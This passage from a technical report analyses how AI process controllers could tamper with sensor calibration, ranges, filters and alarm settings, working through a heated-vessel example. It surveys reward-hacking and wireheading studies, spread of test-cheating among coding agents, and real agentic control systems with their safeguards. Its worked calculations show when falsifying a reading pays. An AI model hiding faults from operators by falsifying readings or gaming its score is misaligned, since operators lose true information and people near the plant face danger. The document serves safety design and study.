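This is the observation function y = h(x; θ) in different notation, where Θ_t^O is whatever determines how the observation O_t depends on the true state S_t. An agent tampers with the input to its reward if it moves Θ^O outside an intended range. The definition must use a range rather than a single value because some changes are normal. For example, a robot changes what it sees whenever it turns its head.

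In one illustration, an agent on a grid earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can also visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

An agent can tamper in this sense without changing any setting. If the vessel's controller could send a trickle of cold liquid past the temperature probe, the reading would fall while the rest of the liquid stayed hot. The transmitter would be working correctly, but its reading would no longer represent the temperature of most of the liquid in the vessel.

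For the settings in this reference, the intended range depends on different kinds of evidence.

| Setting | What the intended value depends on | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter range | The control system's copy of the range, the setpoint and the alarm limits | The two configurations |
| Calibration offset | The sensor's actual error | A fresh comparison with a known temperature |
| Filter time constant | The noise, and how much lag the loop can take | Tests and tuning records for the loop |
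| Alarm deadband and delays | The normal reading, the noise and the time operators need | The master alarm database |

The offset is the hardest of these settings to judge because a value that corrects one sensor can falsify another's readings. No fixed range of offsets can therefore separate calibration from tampering. Everitt and colleagues leave it to the designers to specify the intended range, which works if the designers know it in advance. But where recalibration is routine, the right offset changes as the sensor ages. A controller that both estimates the sensor's error and writes the correction is in effect deciding what counts as tampering.

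Tummala and Hartmann distinguish between doing the sensing and having authority over how it is done. A plant could apply this by letting the controller write an offset only after a technician has measured the error.

### A worked incentive

Suppose the liquid in the vessel now reacts and gives off heat. The controller has shut off the steam and fully opened a cooling valve, but the true temperature is stuck at 186 °C, while the setpoint is still 180 °C. The controller loses 1 point per hour for each degree of difference between the displayed temperature and the setpoint, and 1,000 points if the trip activates.

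With an accurate reading, it loses 6 points an hour, or 144 a day. If it writes an offset of −6 °C, the screen shows 180 °C and the loss stops, although the liquid is as hot as before. The offset pays if

144 > 1,000 × Δp

where Δp is the amount it adds to the day's chance of a trip. The break-even point is 14.4 percentage points.

The offset would probably add much less than that. The high alarm now sounds when the true temperature is 196 °C, so if the temperature rose at 2 °C a minute, operators would have 2 minutes before the trip instead of 5. Suppose such an upset happens on one day in 20, and operators prevent the trip 80% of the time with 5 minutes' warning but only 30% of the time with 2. The daily chance of a trip then rises from 1% to 3.5%. This increase loses the controller an average of 25 points a day, so its net gain is 119 points a day.

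The trip penalty would have to exceed 5,760 points for this offset to lower the controller's score. If the trip uses the same transmitter as the controller, no penalty would be high enough, because the trip would then act at a true 206 °C instead of 200 °C. The offset would make trips less likely, so a larger penalty would give the controller more reason to use it.

The controller gains from the offset only when the cooling is too weak to hold the liquid at 180 °C, which is also when operators most need to know the true temperature. Once the cooling recovered, an ordinary PI loop would keep the liquid at 186 °C until someone removed the offset.

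Whether the controller distorts the reading also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose an accurate reading would prompt operators to repair the cooling within two days. The controller would then lose 288 points in total by keeping the reading accurate. Adding the offset would hide the fault, and the controller would lose 25 points a day for as long as the offset stayed. After about 12 days, it would have lost more points than if it had kept the reading accurate. A controller that plans a month ahead and can predict the repair would therefore leave the reading alone, while one that plans only a day ahead would add the offset.

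### Why needing the reading restrains tampering

In the worked case, the controller also uses the reading to avoid trips. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent and its reward function share an observation, the agent's need for information partly restrains tampering. This need restrains a controller more when the distortion destroys information.

A calibration offset doesn't destroy any information about the true temperature. A controller that has stored the −6 °C offset it wrote can add 6 °C back to each reading before choosing an action, while its score is still calculated from the false reading.

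A controller could also lower the top of the range to 180 °C in both the transmitter and the control system. If the signal stops at the top of the range, every temperature above 180 °C reads as 180 °C. The displayed error is then zero, but the controller can't distinguish 181 °C from 199 °C. Suppose that losing the alarm and its own ability to stop the feed in an emergency adds 20 percentage points to the day's chance of a trip. The expected loss is 200 points, more than the 144 points that capping the reading avoids, so the controller doesn't gain by capping it.

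Suppose the controller also has a second, accurate sensor for its own use, while the score and the alarm still depend on the first. It can cap the first reading and still detect a dangerous rise. If the added risk falls to 5 percentage points, capping the reading gains the controller 94 points a day. Engineers might install the second sensor to make control safer, but it removes the main reason not to tamper with the first. The controller would have no such incentive if the score came from a sensor it couldn't write to.

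### When tampering always wins

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that under certain conditions an agent always does better by manipulating its reward. (Wireheading means controlling the reward signal directly instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof makes three assumptions:

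- A manipulating action gives an expected reward of 1 in every state.
- No action that works on the task gives an expected reward above some limit r, which is below 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. An agent that manipulates forever earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest total possible. An agent that works on the task for one step earns at most r on that step, and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

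1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is positive however patient the agent is. If honest work earns at most 0.9, each step of it costs the agent at least 0.1.

The lemma assumes much more than is true of the vessel. An offset of −6 °C gives a perfect reading only while the liquid is at 186 °C, and it does not prevent the loss of 1,000 points in a trip. An offset also stays in place after one write, so ordinary control actions can then earn full marks, which breaks the second assumption. The lemma also describes the best possible policy, which may differ from what a controller would learn in practice.

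Africa and Ting tested the idea by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward came from an external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

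When Llama graded itself on summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05. Both were about 0.20 in the control condition, so the model was already poor at the task. The incentive caused only part of the inflation, since grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap under self-grading was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can tamper with its grades and still do the task.

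This experiment differs greatly from controlling a heated vessel. The models produced the grade directly and received the reward at once, and a high grade had no bad consequences. A plant controller would have to discover that writing to a transmitter improves its score, and it would face physical consequences such as trips.

### Experiments with altered sensors and reset buttons

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used a reward more like a controller's. Simulated agents had three needs that grew over time, somewhat like hunger, and earned reward for reducing them. The agents also had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Some had an extra action that reset all their needs to zero.

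An agent could never earn much reward by relieving its needs, because it can't relieve more need than it has accumulated. Metoyer proved that an agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and still finishing the task.

But the agents didn't learn to do this. A standard learning algorithm solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available and in 71 of 80 without it. With the reset, the agents usually found the key but rarely opened the door, and their behaviour stayed close to random. The easy reward seems to have kept them from learning the task, so a tampering option can do harm even where the best policy would barely use it.

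With a penalty of 0.1 points per reset, agents went back to doing the task in all 20 runs, although in seven of those runs they still pressed the button at least once per attempt. With a penalty of 0.01 points, they went back to the task in only three runs.

A penalty for writing offsets would have to recur, because an offset keeps reducing the displayed error while it stays in place. If nobody repaired the vessel's cooling, the offset would reduce the total displayed error by 4,320 points over 30 days, so a one-off penalty of 200 points would deter only a controller with a short planning horizon. A penalty of more than 144 points for each day an unapproved offset remains would remove the gain.

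Another experiment, Camera Dropbox, is closer to sensor tampering. An agent on a small grid is meant to put one object in a box while a camera watches, but it can block the camera and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of the experiment, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5% of the time. The rate was zero under MONA, a training method in which the agent looks only a short way ahead and an overseer's approval replaces longer-term consequences.

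That result relied on a perfect overseer. The original paper, *MONA* (2025), found that very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval, although without approval the agent had to look further ahead to learn the task. A short horizon alone wouldn't prevent cheating on the vessel, because the offset improves the score within the first hour, so the overseer would also have to disapprove of writing the offset.

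In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaner trained only on a proxy score reached 23 proxy points by using a "cover" action, but its true score was 0. A second agent, trained with an added constraint, never used the cover action and had a true score of 2 out of a possible 4. It also reached 23 proxy points, so the proxy score alone couldn't distinguish the two agents.

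In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested reinforcement learning agents in a simulated garden where stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. They also gave simulated robots a bonus for movements that would make a sensor malfunction. The standard agents exploited both flaws.

These are all small simulations. No published experiment appears to have let a process controller change its own transmitter range, offset, filter or alarm settings and recorded whether it misused them. We therefore don't know how easily a controller would discover the 144 points a day available in the vessel example. A controller that learns by trial and error might never try changing these settings, while a language-model agent could work out the effect from the instrument's manual.

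### Cheating that spreads between agents

If a plant has several AI controllers, they may read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads this way in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

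Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents who had seen only honest work. Part of the effect came from the rules rather than from teammates. When single agents with an empty record were told that code passing the visible tests was accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

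An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the cheat was accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem. This effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

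The model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A maintenance log could play the same role as Vaid's shared record. Suppose one controller writes an offset that hides a cooling fault, and the plant's software marks the loop as back within limits. Other controllers reading the log would find the offset listed as an accepted fix for a persistent error, and it would look the same as the many justified recalibrations in the log. Vaid's experiments don't show whether those controllers would copy it, because all the tasks were programming problems and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

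### When a well-meaning assistant hides information

An AI controller might also distort readings to help the operators. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as a human, but only the human knows the details of those goals at the start. Each may see things that the other doesn't. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that gives the human less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have.

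"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" gives three reasons why even the best possible assistant might interfere with what a human observes. One is that the assistant may know something it can't tell the human directly. For example, a person has to choose one of ten software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible, so its best move is to hide the incompatible ones. Similarly, a plant controller that knew a sensor was faulty but couldn't tell the operator might silence that sensor's alarms.

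The assistant may also distort what the human sees to learn what the human prefers. If the human picks whichever option looks best on the screen, a choice that includes a falsified option can reveal more than a choice between the real ones. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that makes one of two similar computers look like a different type to find out which type the person likes.

The third reason is that people make mistakes, and they are more likely to choose wrongly when the difference between options looks small. Suppose the better of two options is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability, and the worse is worth nothing. A full description reveals the exact value, while a summary only identifies the better option, which is worth 4 points on average. In Emmons and colleagues' model of human error, the human earns about 3.93 points on average from the summary and 3.86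 from the full description, because the summary makes mistakes less likely when the difference is only 1 point.

The first two reasons disappear if the human and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions. A controller that can send messages should therefore report the faulty sensor instead of silencing its alarms. Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes time and that people can misunderstand it. The third reason can remain even when the assistant has no private information.

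It also matters whether the human knows what the assistant is doing. If the person choosing software knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions, they learn more from the shortened list than they would from the full one. Similarly, if a controller widens the deadbands on chattering alarms, operators can allow for this only if they know about it, even if the change was meant to help them.

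### Mistakes, bad metrics and tampering

A controller might write an offset of −6 °C because it wrongly concluded that the sensor reads high, or because the write improves its score. Everitt and colleagues define tampering without reference to intentions, so either write would count as tampering if it took the offset outside its intended range.

One way to tell a mistaken calibration from a write that only improves the controller's score is to ask whether the controller would still make the change if its score came from laboratory tests. It would still make the mistaken calibration but not the other write. Engineers could run this comparison in a simulation, but on a live plant they would have to rely on outside evidence. Even a write made only for the score needn't involve a plan to deceive anyone, since training can reinforce a habit that raises the score in a controller that has no concept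 of the operators' beliefs.

Sometimes the metric is at fault. Suppose engineers score a controller on the number of new alarms and let it tune the alarm settings. In the earlier half-hour example, a deadband of 12.5 °C reduced three alarms to one, and a five-minute on-delay removed them all. A controller that chose the on-delay would get the best score, but the operators would miss a rise to 198 °C. If the engineers had approved delays of up to five minutes, that choice wouldn't be tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but it would be just as dangerous.

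A controller can also game its score without changing any measurement. In the worked case, raising the setpoint to 186 °C would bring the displayed error to zero, but the operators could see the change.

These causes need different remedies. Better calibration evidence would correct the mistaken offset but would not fix the alarm metric, and a better alarm metric would not stop a controller from gaining from a false temperature reading.

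### Remedies in the objective

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to design a reward so that an agent gains nothing by distorting its input. One is a history-based reward, which depends on everything the agent has observed and done, not just on the latest reading. For the vessel, this reward could use the log of offset writes. If the log shows an unapproved offset of −6 °C and the screen shows 180 °C, the score uses 186 °C and the controller loses its 144 points a day after all.

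A suitable history-based reward exists whenever some fixed, non-random policy reliably does the task. The reward can stop as soon as the history shows that the agent has departed from that policy. This construction is useless in practice, because engineers who already had such a policy could install it directly. A practical reward has to recognise good results from many different policies. The vessel's version also needs a complete log and independent evidence for each justified recalibration.

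The other approach, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the true state. The vessel's controller could have a model that predicts how its actions affect both the liquid and the reading. An accurate model predicts that an offset of −6 °C lowers the reading immediately but doesn't cool the liquid. The controller's estimate of the temperature therefore stays at 186 °C, and the offset doesn't change its score.

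This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations reveal the true state at least some of the time. A single temperature reading can't reveal its own offset, and training a model just to predict that reading does little to make it track the liquid's true state. Training it to predict occasional laboratory samples as well would encourage that tracking.

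The model must also stay accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges this condition but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. In a plant, the damage could be slower if retraining on distorted readings gradually pulls the model towards the false temperature.

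An agent might also gain by changing the model. Everitt and colleagues propose having the agent plan as if its current model will also choose its later actions. Under their assumptions, the agent then has no incentive to influence future versions of the model.

Opryshko and colleagues tested a related idea, in which an agent uses its current values to decide whether to learn from a new experience. When a reward is surprising, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without learning from it, and discards the experience if learning would lead to behaviour that scores worse by its current estimates. This prevented most of the cheating in their simulations while still letting the agents improve. But the agents needed initial data free of cheating, and in the tomato garden the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect. An industrial plant would need a period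 of trustworthy records and a process model that didn't depend on the altered sensor.

A simpler remedy is to score the controller on a measurement it can't change, such as the daily laboratory test. This turns the problem back into controlled sensing, at least for scoring. But one result a day gives the controller much less to learn from than a temperature reading every 20 seconds.

These remedies depend on engineers designing the controller's objective. Engineers at a plant that uses a general-purpose language model don't control how the developer trained it, and mostly supply instructions. Telling the model to keep the liquid at 180 °C, and to report when it can't, is better than telling it to keep the reading at 180 °C. But an instruction doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the engineers still have to decide which settings the model can change.

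## Which measurement settings AI controllers can write today

No published AI controller appears to have documented permission to write a transmitter range, calibration offset, filter time or alarm deadband. Most write setpoints, valve positions or heater powers. But several controllers that run on real equipment use interfaces that can carry almost any setting, and what they are allowed to write depends on each site's configuration.

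### From a tool call to a plant setting

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program that reads the text and writes the value. *Beyond touch-based HMI* (Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple program of this kind, built for a Siemens programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer that runs machines. The model's instructions list each value it is responsible for, with a name, a data type and an identifier, such as "ns=4;i=12" for the temperature.

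If an operator asks for a 10% lower temperature, the model picks one of three tools (read, write or adjust) and supplies the value's identifier and the size of the change. The tool is an ordinary Python function that connects to the PLC through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data, and changes the value. Control engineers usually call such a named value a tag; the OPC UA term is node.

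The test PLC had four tags: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Five models each received 50 commands, and together they carried out 235 of the 250 correctly. The most common error was a lost minus sign, so that a command to reduce the speed by 10 raised it by 10. In three cases, a model ran a tool twice.

These slips would be harder to notice in a calibration offset. Suppose the heated vessel's sensor reads 5 °C high, and an agent should correct it with an offset of −5 °C. If the agent omits the minus sign, the reading will be 10 °C high and the loop will cool the vessel to a true 170 °C. If it subtracts 5 °C twice, the reading will be 5 °C low and the vessel will settle at a true 185 °C. In both cases the displayed temperature will return to 180 °C.

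None of the four tags was a measurement setting, but the same tools would work on one. The write tool takes an identifier and a number, whether the number is a setpoint or a filter time. OPC UA's alarm model also includes on-delays and off-delays, so a server can offer these alongside the process values. Permissions in the server and the tool determine whether an agent can change them. The list in the model's instructions doesn't restrict access, because a model can supply an identifier that isn't on it.

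Engineers can also give the agent more limited tools. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated factory with six modules. The agents' tools call OPC UA methods, and each method makes a module perform one of its skills. An agent with only these tools can't write to an arbitrary tag, but it could still change a measurement setting if one of the methods did so.

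Many particle accelerators use different control software, called EPICS. Its basic unit is the process variable, which can hold a setpoint, a reading or a parameter. Teaching slides from the Berlin research centre HZB (2024) define it as a named piece of data with attributes such as its units, alarm status and normal operating range. An EPICS record for an analog input has separate fields for smoothing, an adjustment offset and alarm hysteresis, and other programs can address each field by name.

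EPICS can protect these fields separately. According to EPICS's *IOC Access Security*, the standard records put the main value, the command and the reset at a lower access level than all other fields. A site can therefore let an agent write a record's main value but not its smoothing or hysteresis. This doesn't protect a calibration offset kept in a separate record, because the offset is then that record's main value.

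### Settings in the control system and in the transmitter

A write to a PLC tag or an EPICS record changes the control system's settings. It changes the range, damping or calibration stored in the transmitter only if other software passes the change on, for example as a HART command. The distinction is less clear with Fieldbus instruments, because the input block and its alarm limits may be inside the transmitter.

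An agent that can't write to the transmitter can still falsify its reading by shifting the control system's copy of the range, which has the same effect as a calibration offset. Lists of permitted writes therefore need to cover both the transmitter and the control system. Blocking HART commands protects the transmitter's settings but leaves the control system's own scale, filter and alarm settings exposed.

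### Agents for process plants

Some research systems have so few outputs that it is easy to tell what they can change. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, Vyas and Mercangöz had an agent switch a heater on and off to keep a small laboratory device between 25 and 27 °C. A second language-model agent checked each decision. GPT-3.5 chose correctly on the first try about 60% of the time, and GPT-4o more than 99%.

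Vyas and Mercangöz's later paper, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), had the model set the power of two heaters, each between 0 and 0.3 watts. Validation agents checked whether each proposal would bring the average temperature closer to the setpoint and keep the powers within limits. On the physical device, GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. Each decision took 34 seconds on average, partly because the temperatures kept changing while the model revised its answer.

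The fault-recovery system in *From Detection to Action* has a wider range of outputs. Its agents switch pumps and valves in a simulated mixing unit and change the setpoints of PID loops in a simulated reactor. A program simulates each plan and checks it against the plant's limits before carrying it out.

One of the faults in the mixing unit is a faulty sensor, where correcting the measurement might help, but the agents could only operate pumps and valves. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in six, failing when it unnecessarily bypassed equipment that still worked. With a degraded pump, 71 of GPT-4o-mini's 184 attempts to switch on equipment involved equipment that its instructions didn't allow for the chosen plan, so software outside the model has to enforce the limits.

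In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a DeepSeek model wrote two composition setpoints for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, while conventional controllers moved the valves. Before accepting a proposal, a program copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy forward 30 minutes and checked nine limits. The model did better than a standard predictive controller at moving the column to new targets under unusual conditions, but its accumulated error was about ten times the predictive controller's when rejecting disturbances.

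In the simulation, this check starts from the column's true state. On a real column, it would have to start from the readings, so a false offset could also mislead it. A proposal could then pass because the simulated column was cooler than the real one.

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, gave each control loop in a dairy barn's ventilation system its own agent. Each agent uses a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card and is given its loop's setpoint and priority. When the agents' outputs conflict, fixed rules choose between them. These rules limit how the agents can act on the barn, but there is no firm evidence on whether the agents can change how its sensors report measurements.

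*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes the Autonomous Action Execution framework, which separates the model from the plant more strictly. The language model only observes the plant and proposes actions, and conventional software verifies and executes them. The verifier follows the connections in the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram. It checks that the tag exists, that the plant can actuate it, and that the action is consistent with the equipment's fail-safe state. It also checks what the action would affect downstream.

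The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. All the scenarios were synthetic. The verifier caught every unsafe action in the categories it covered, and every bad proposal in a separate test with 43 crafted proposals. A check for whether the plant can actuate a tag might reject a write to a transmitter's filter, depending on how the framework classifies that tag. Piping diagrams don't normally give the correct damping or calibration offset, so a diagram alone couldn't show whether a proposed value was right.

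### Osprey and agents at X-ray facilities

Language-model agents already write to real equipment at particle accelerators. Osprey, a framework developed at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, connects interchangeable language models to an accelerator's control system. In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) describe its use at the laboratory's Advanced Light Source, which produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations.

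In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to move magnets called insertion devices through their range while measuring the beam's height. The agent looked up three days of data to find the range, wrote a script, moved the magnets through 30 positions in each direction and plotted the result. Preparing the scan took the agent a few minutes and would have taken an expert several hours, according to *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025).

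The facility's control system has more than 230,000 process variables, and the agent can search about 10,000 of them by description. It may not have permission to write to all of these, and operators must approve every write.

Osprey's *Architecture Overview* gives the steps of a write, using the example of raising a magnet's current from 1.2 to 1.7 amps:

1. Osprey checks that the site has enabled writes.
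2. It checks that 1.7 amps is within the limits for that channel.
3. It asks the operator to approve the new value.
4. It writes the value and confirms the result.

For a calibration offset, the last step would confirm that the new number was in place, but not that it matched the sensor's error. Each site also chooses what needs operator approval, since Osprey's *Production Systems* lists modes that require it for all code, for EPICS writes only, or for nothing.

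Osprey also runs at the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of its uses there are read-only. For the rest, software checks each write against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each channel. The agent currently changes the machine only during well-defined measurement procedures, such as a magnet scan that measures beam quality. The paper doesn't list the allowed channels, so it's unclear whether they include any measurement settings.

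In one task, the agent did configure a measurement. It set up and triggered a fast recording that the facility doesn't make continuously, to find the source of a 60 Hz vibration in the beam. The agent traced part of the problem to one power supply, which staff will now inspect. This write affected which data the system recorded, but it didn't shift or smooth any reading.

At the facility's X-ray microscopes, an agent's main job is to measure. One agent chooses where to scan a sample. Du and colleagues also describe an agent that focuses the microscope automatically by moving an X-ray lens through a series of positions and picking the one with the sharpest images. Focusing changes the observation function, so this is the clearest documented case of an AI controller adjusting its own measurements. The agent probably has little to gain by distorting the image, because a sharper image normally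 contains more information about the sample.

The checks differ between tools. BAIT MCP, a tool server for these instruments, acts as soon as an agent calls it and leaves approval to the agent's own software. Without an approval step there, the agent would move hardware unreviewed by a human. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a system at another X-ray facility, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs experiments and must ask the operator before high-stakes actions. The system relies on device controllers and separate safety systems to prevent damage and injury. These can block an unsafe motor movement but might accept a wrong filter time as valid.

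In the table, "excluded" means the system's documented outputs include no measurement settings, and "unclear" means there is no firm evidence either way.

| System | Reads | Writes | Check before a write | Ran on | Measurement settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single heater | One temperature | Heater on or off | Second language-model agent | Laboratory device | Excluded |
| Two heaters | Two temperatures | Two heater powers | Predicted temperature, power limits | Laboratory device and simulation | Excluded |
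| Mixing unit and reactor | Levels, flows, temperatures, equipment states | Pumps, valves, PID setpoints | Simulation and fixed rules | Simulation | Excluded |
| Distillation column | Compositions, flows, feed conditions | Two composition setpoints | Fixed rules, 30-minute simulation | Simulation | Excluded |
| Siemens PLC | Four tags | The same four tags | None described | Real PLC | Excluded |
| Six-module factory | Factory state | Calls to machine skills | Unclear | Simulation | Unclear |
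| Dairy barn | Loop conditions | Ventilation commands | Fixed priority rules | Four-day test scenario | Unclear |
| Autonomous Action Execution | Plant states, trends, diagrams, procedures | Proposals that other software executes | Plant diagram, forbidden actions | Synthetic scenarios | Unclear |
| Osprey, Advanced Light Source | Live and archived data | Insertion device positions and other channels | Limits, operator approval | Real accelerator | Unclear |
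| Osprey, Advanced Photon Source | Live and archived data | Allowed channels | Channel list and limits | Real accelerator | Recording triggers in reach, others unclear |
| X-ray microscope | Images | Scan positions, focus | Depends on the tools | Real instrument | Scanning and focus in reach, others unclear |
| Lightfall beamline | Instrument data | Scans and other instrument actions | Confirmation for high-stakes actions | Real instrument | Unclear |

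### Working plants and control-system configuration

Reinforcement learning reached working plants before language models did. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies tested it on the cooling systems of two facilities. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, reported in 2022 that its controller had run a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days. These results don't show whether either controller could also write measurement settings. Language models are now being tried on cooling too. Hewlett Packard's *LLM Agentic Explainable Control* compares two small models that operate cooling towers and cabinet valves in a liquid-cooling scenario, but it is unclear whether they have access to sensor settings.

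Agents that help engineers configure a control system may get access to measurement settings sooner than agents that run the process. AVEVA's *AI Security, Exploring DevOps use cases with an eye for security* (2026), a set of slides from an industrial software company, proposes connecting language models to control systems and lists updating "point configs" as one use. A point is a tag, and its configuration commonly includes scale and alarm limits. The slides don't specify which fields an agent could change, and they also propose testing changes in a sandbox where agents can roll them back. But an agent with this job would need write access to some configuration fields, even if it wasn't allowed to move a valve.

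## Preventing and detecting harmful changes to measurement settings

The most direct safeguard is to make a measurement setting read-only for the AI controller. Some transmitters have a write-protect switch or jumper, which someone has to move by hand at the instrument. Others have a software lock, sometimes with a password, but a program that can unlock it can still change the settings. On some models, such as the Rosemount 644, the lock is off by default, so someone has to turn it on.

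### Locks on transmitters

FieldComm Group's *SafeHART* (2023), a set of webinar slides from the organisation behind the HART protocol, describes a newer digital lock. In a small plant, a person can lock and unlock each instrument. In a large one, a dedicated computer generates and stores the locks, and operators never see them. A supervisor can add a second lock. Without these safeguards, an AI controller with an operator's login might be able to have a transmitter unlocked whenever it tried to write to it.

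The slides also describe protection for the messages between instruments and a safety controller. Each message carries an error-checking code and a sequence number, so the receiver can detect corrupted, missing or duplicate messages. These checks don't catch a wrong calibration offset, because the reading is already false when the transmitter sends it.

Locks also slow down useful changes. This probably matters little for the range and the offset, because good smart transmitters drift slowly and a technician usually has to visit the instrument anyway to apply a known temperature. Filters and alarm delays are harder to lock, because engineers may need several attempts to stop an alarm from chattering. The control system's own copies of these settings need separate permissions.

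### IEC 61511 and the trip's sensor

A trip has to work when the ordinary controller is wrong, so its sensor needs stricter protection. The main standard for safety systems in the process industries is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511. Engineers usually summarise its clause 11.6, on field devices, as requiring smart sensors in these systems to be write-protected against remote changes unless a safety review allows them to stay writable.

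FieldComm Group warns that someone might change a transmitter's configuration without updating the safety controller. If that created the earlier mismatch, with the transmitter set to 0–300 °C and the controller to 0–250 °C, the trip would act at a true 240 °C instead of 200 °C.

The standard's first edition, IEC (2003), which was replaced in 2016, also requires designers of safety software to consider what the system should do when a sensor value is out of range, include plausibility checks on every input, and document the program's history of changes. The plausibility checks would catch a broken wire but not the −5 °C offset, because 180 °C is a plausible reading when the vessel is really at 185 °C.

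When software mixes safety functions with ordinary ones, the same edition requires engineers to treat all of it as safety software, at the strictest level any part needs, unless they can show that the parts are independent. Independence would be very hard to show if an AI controller could write the trip's settings.

Wolters Kluwer (2017) describes a safety system as a separate and independent combination of sensors, logic and final elements, such as shut-off valves. But a separate sensor gives little protection if one maintenance program can write to both the control transmitter and the safety transmitter. De Salis, in *CYBER and IEC61511*, describes commercial pressure to use everyday tools for remote access to control systems, which could give one program access to both. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, clause 8.2.4 of the newer edition of IEC 61511 extends the standard to deliberate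 attacks through a security risk assessment. An assessment that lists everything able to write to the safety transmitter should include an AI controller with that access, even though the controller isn't an attacker.

A one-way, read-only connection from the safety system would let the control room see the trip's readings and compare the two sensors without giving the controller a way to change either.

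### Approval, limits and expiry

Some plants will want an AI controller to propose changes to measurement settings. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that practices such as management of change, control of access to software functions, and backups help a plant show it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Plants are often less strict in practice. *How Secure Are Your Smart Field Instruments?* (2022), an article from the certification company UL, reports that technicians usually modify instruments with handheld communicators and that these changes are often missing from the plant's change logs. It also says that the ISA/IEC 62443 security standard requires plants to divide change-management duties. For the vessel, the AI controller could propose an offset, a technician could measure the sensor's error, and an engineer could approve the write.

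Human approval becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Suppose an agent sends an engineer 50 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. The engineer will see a harmful request about once every 20 days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones, and is unlikely to still be reading each request carefully.

Software limits can reduce the number of requests by allowing small changes automatically and blocking or escalating larger ones. The table gives possible limits for the heated vessel.

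| Setting | Automatic changes allowed | Largest effect within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration offset | Up to 2 °C in total since a technician's last calibration | Liquid settles 2 °C from the setpoint |
| Filter time constant | Up to 12 seconds | Reading lags by 0.4 °C when the vessel warms at 2 °C a minute |
| On-delay | Up to 30 seconds | Alarm sounds 1 °C late on the same ramp |
| Deadband | Up to 5 °C | Alarm clears at 185 °C, still above the setpoint |
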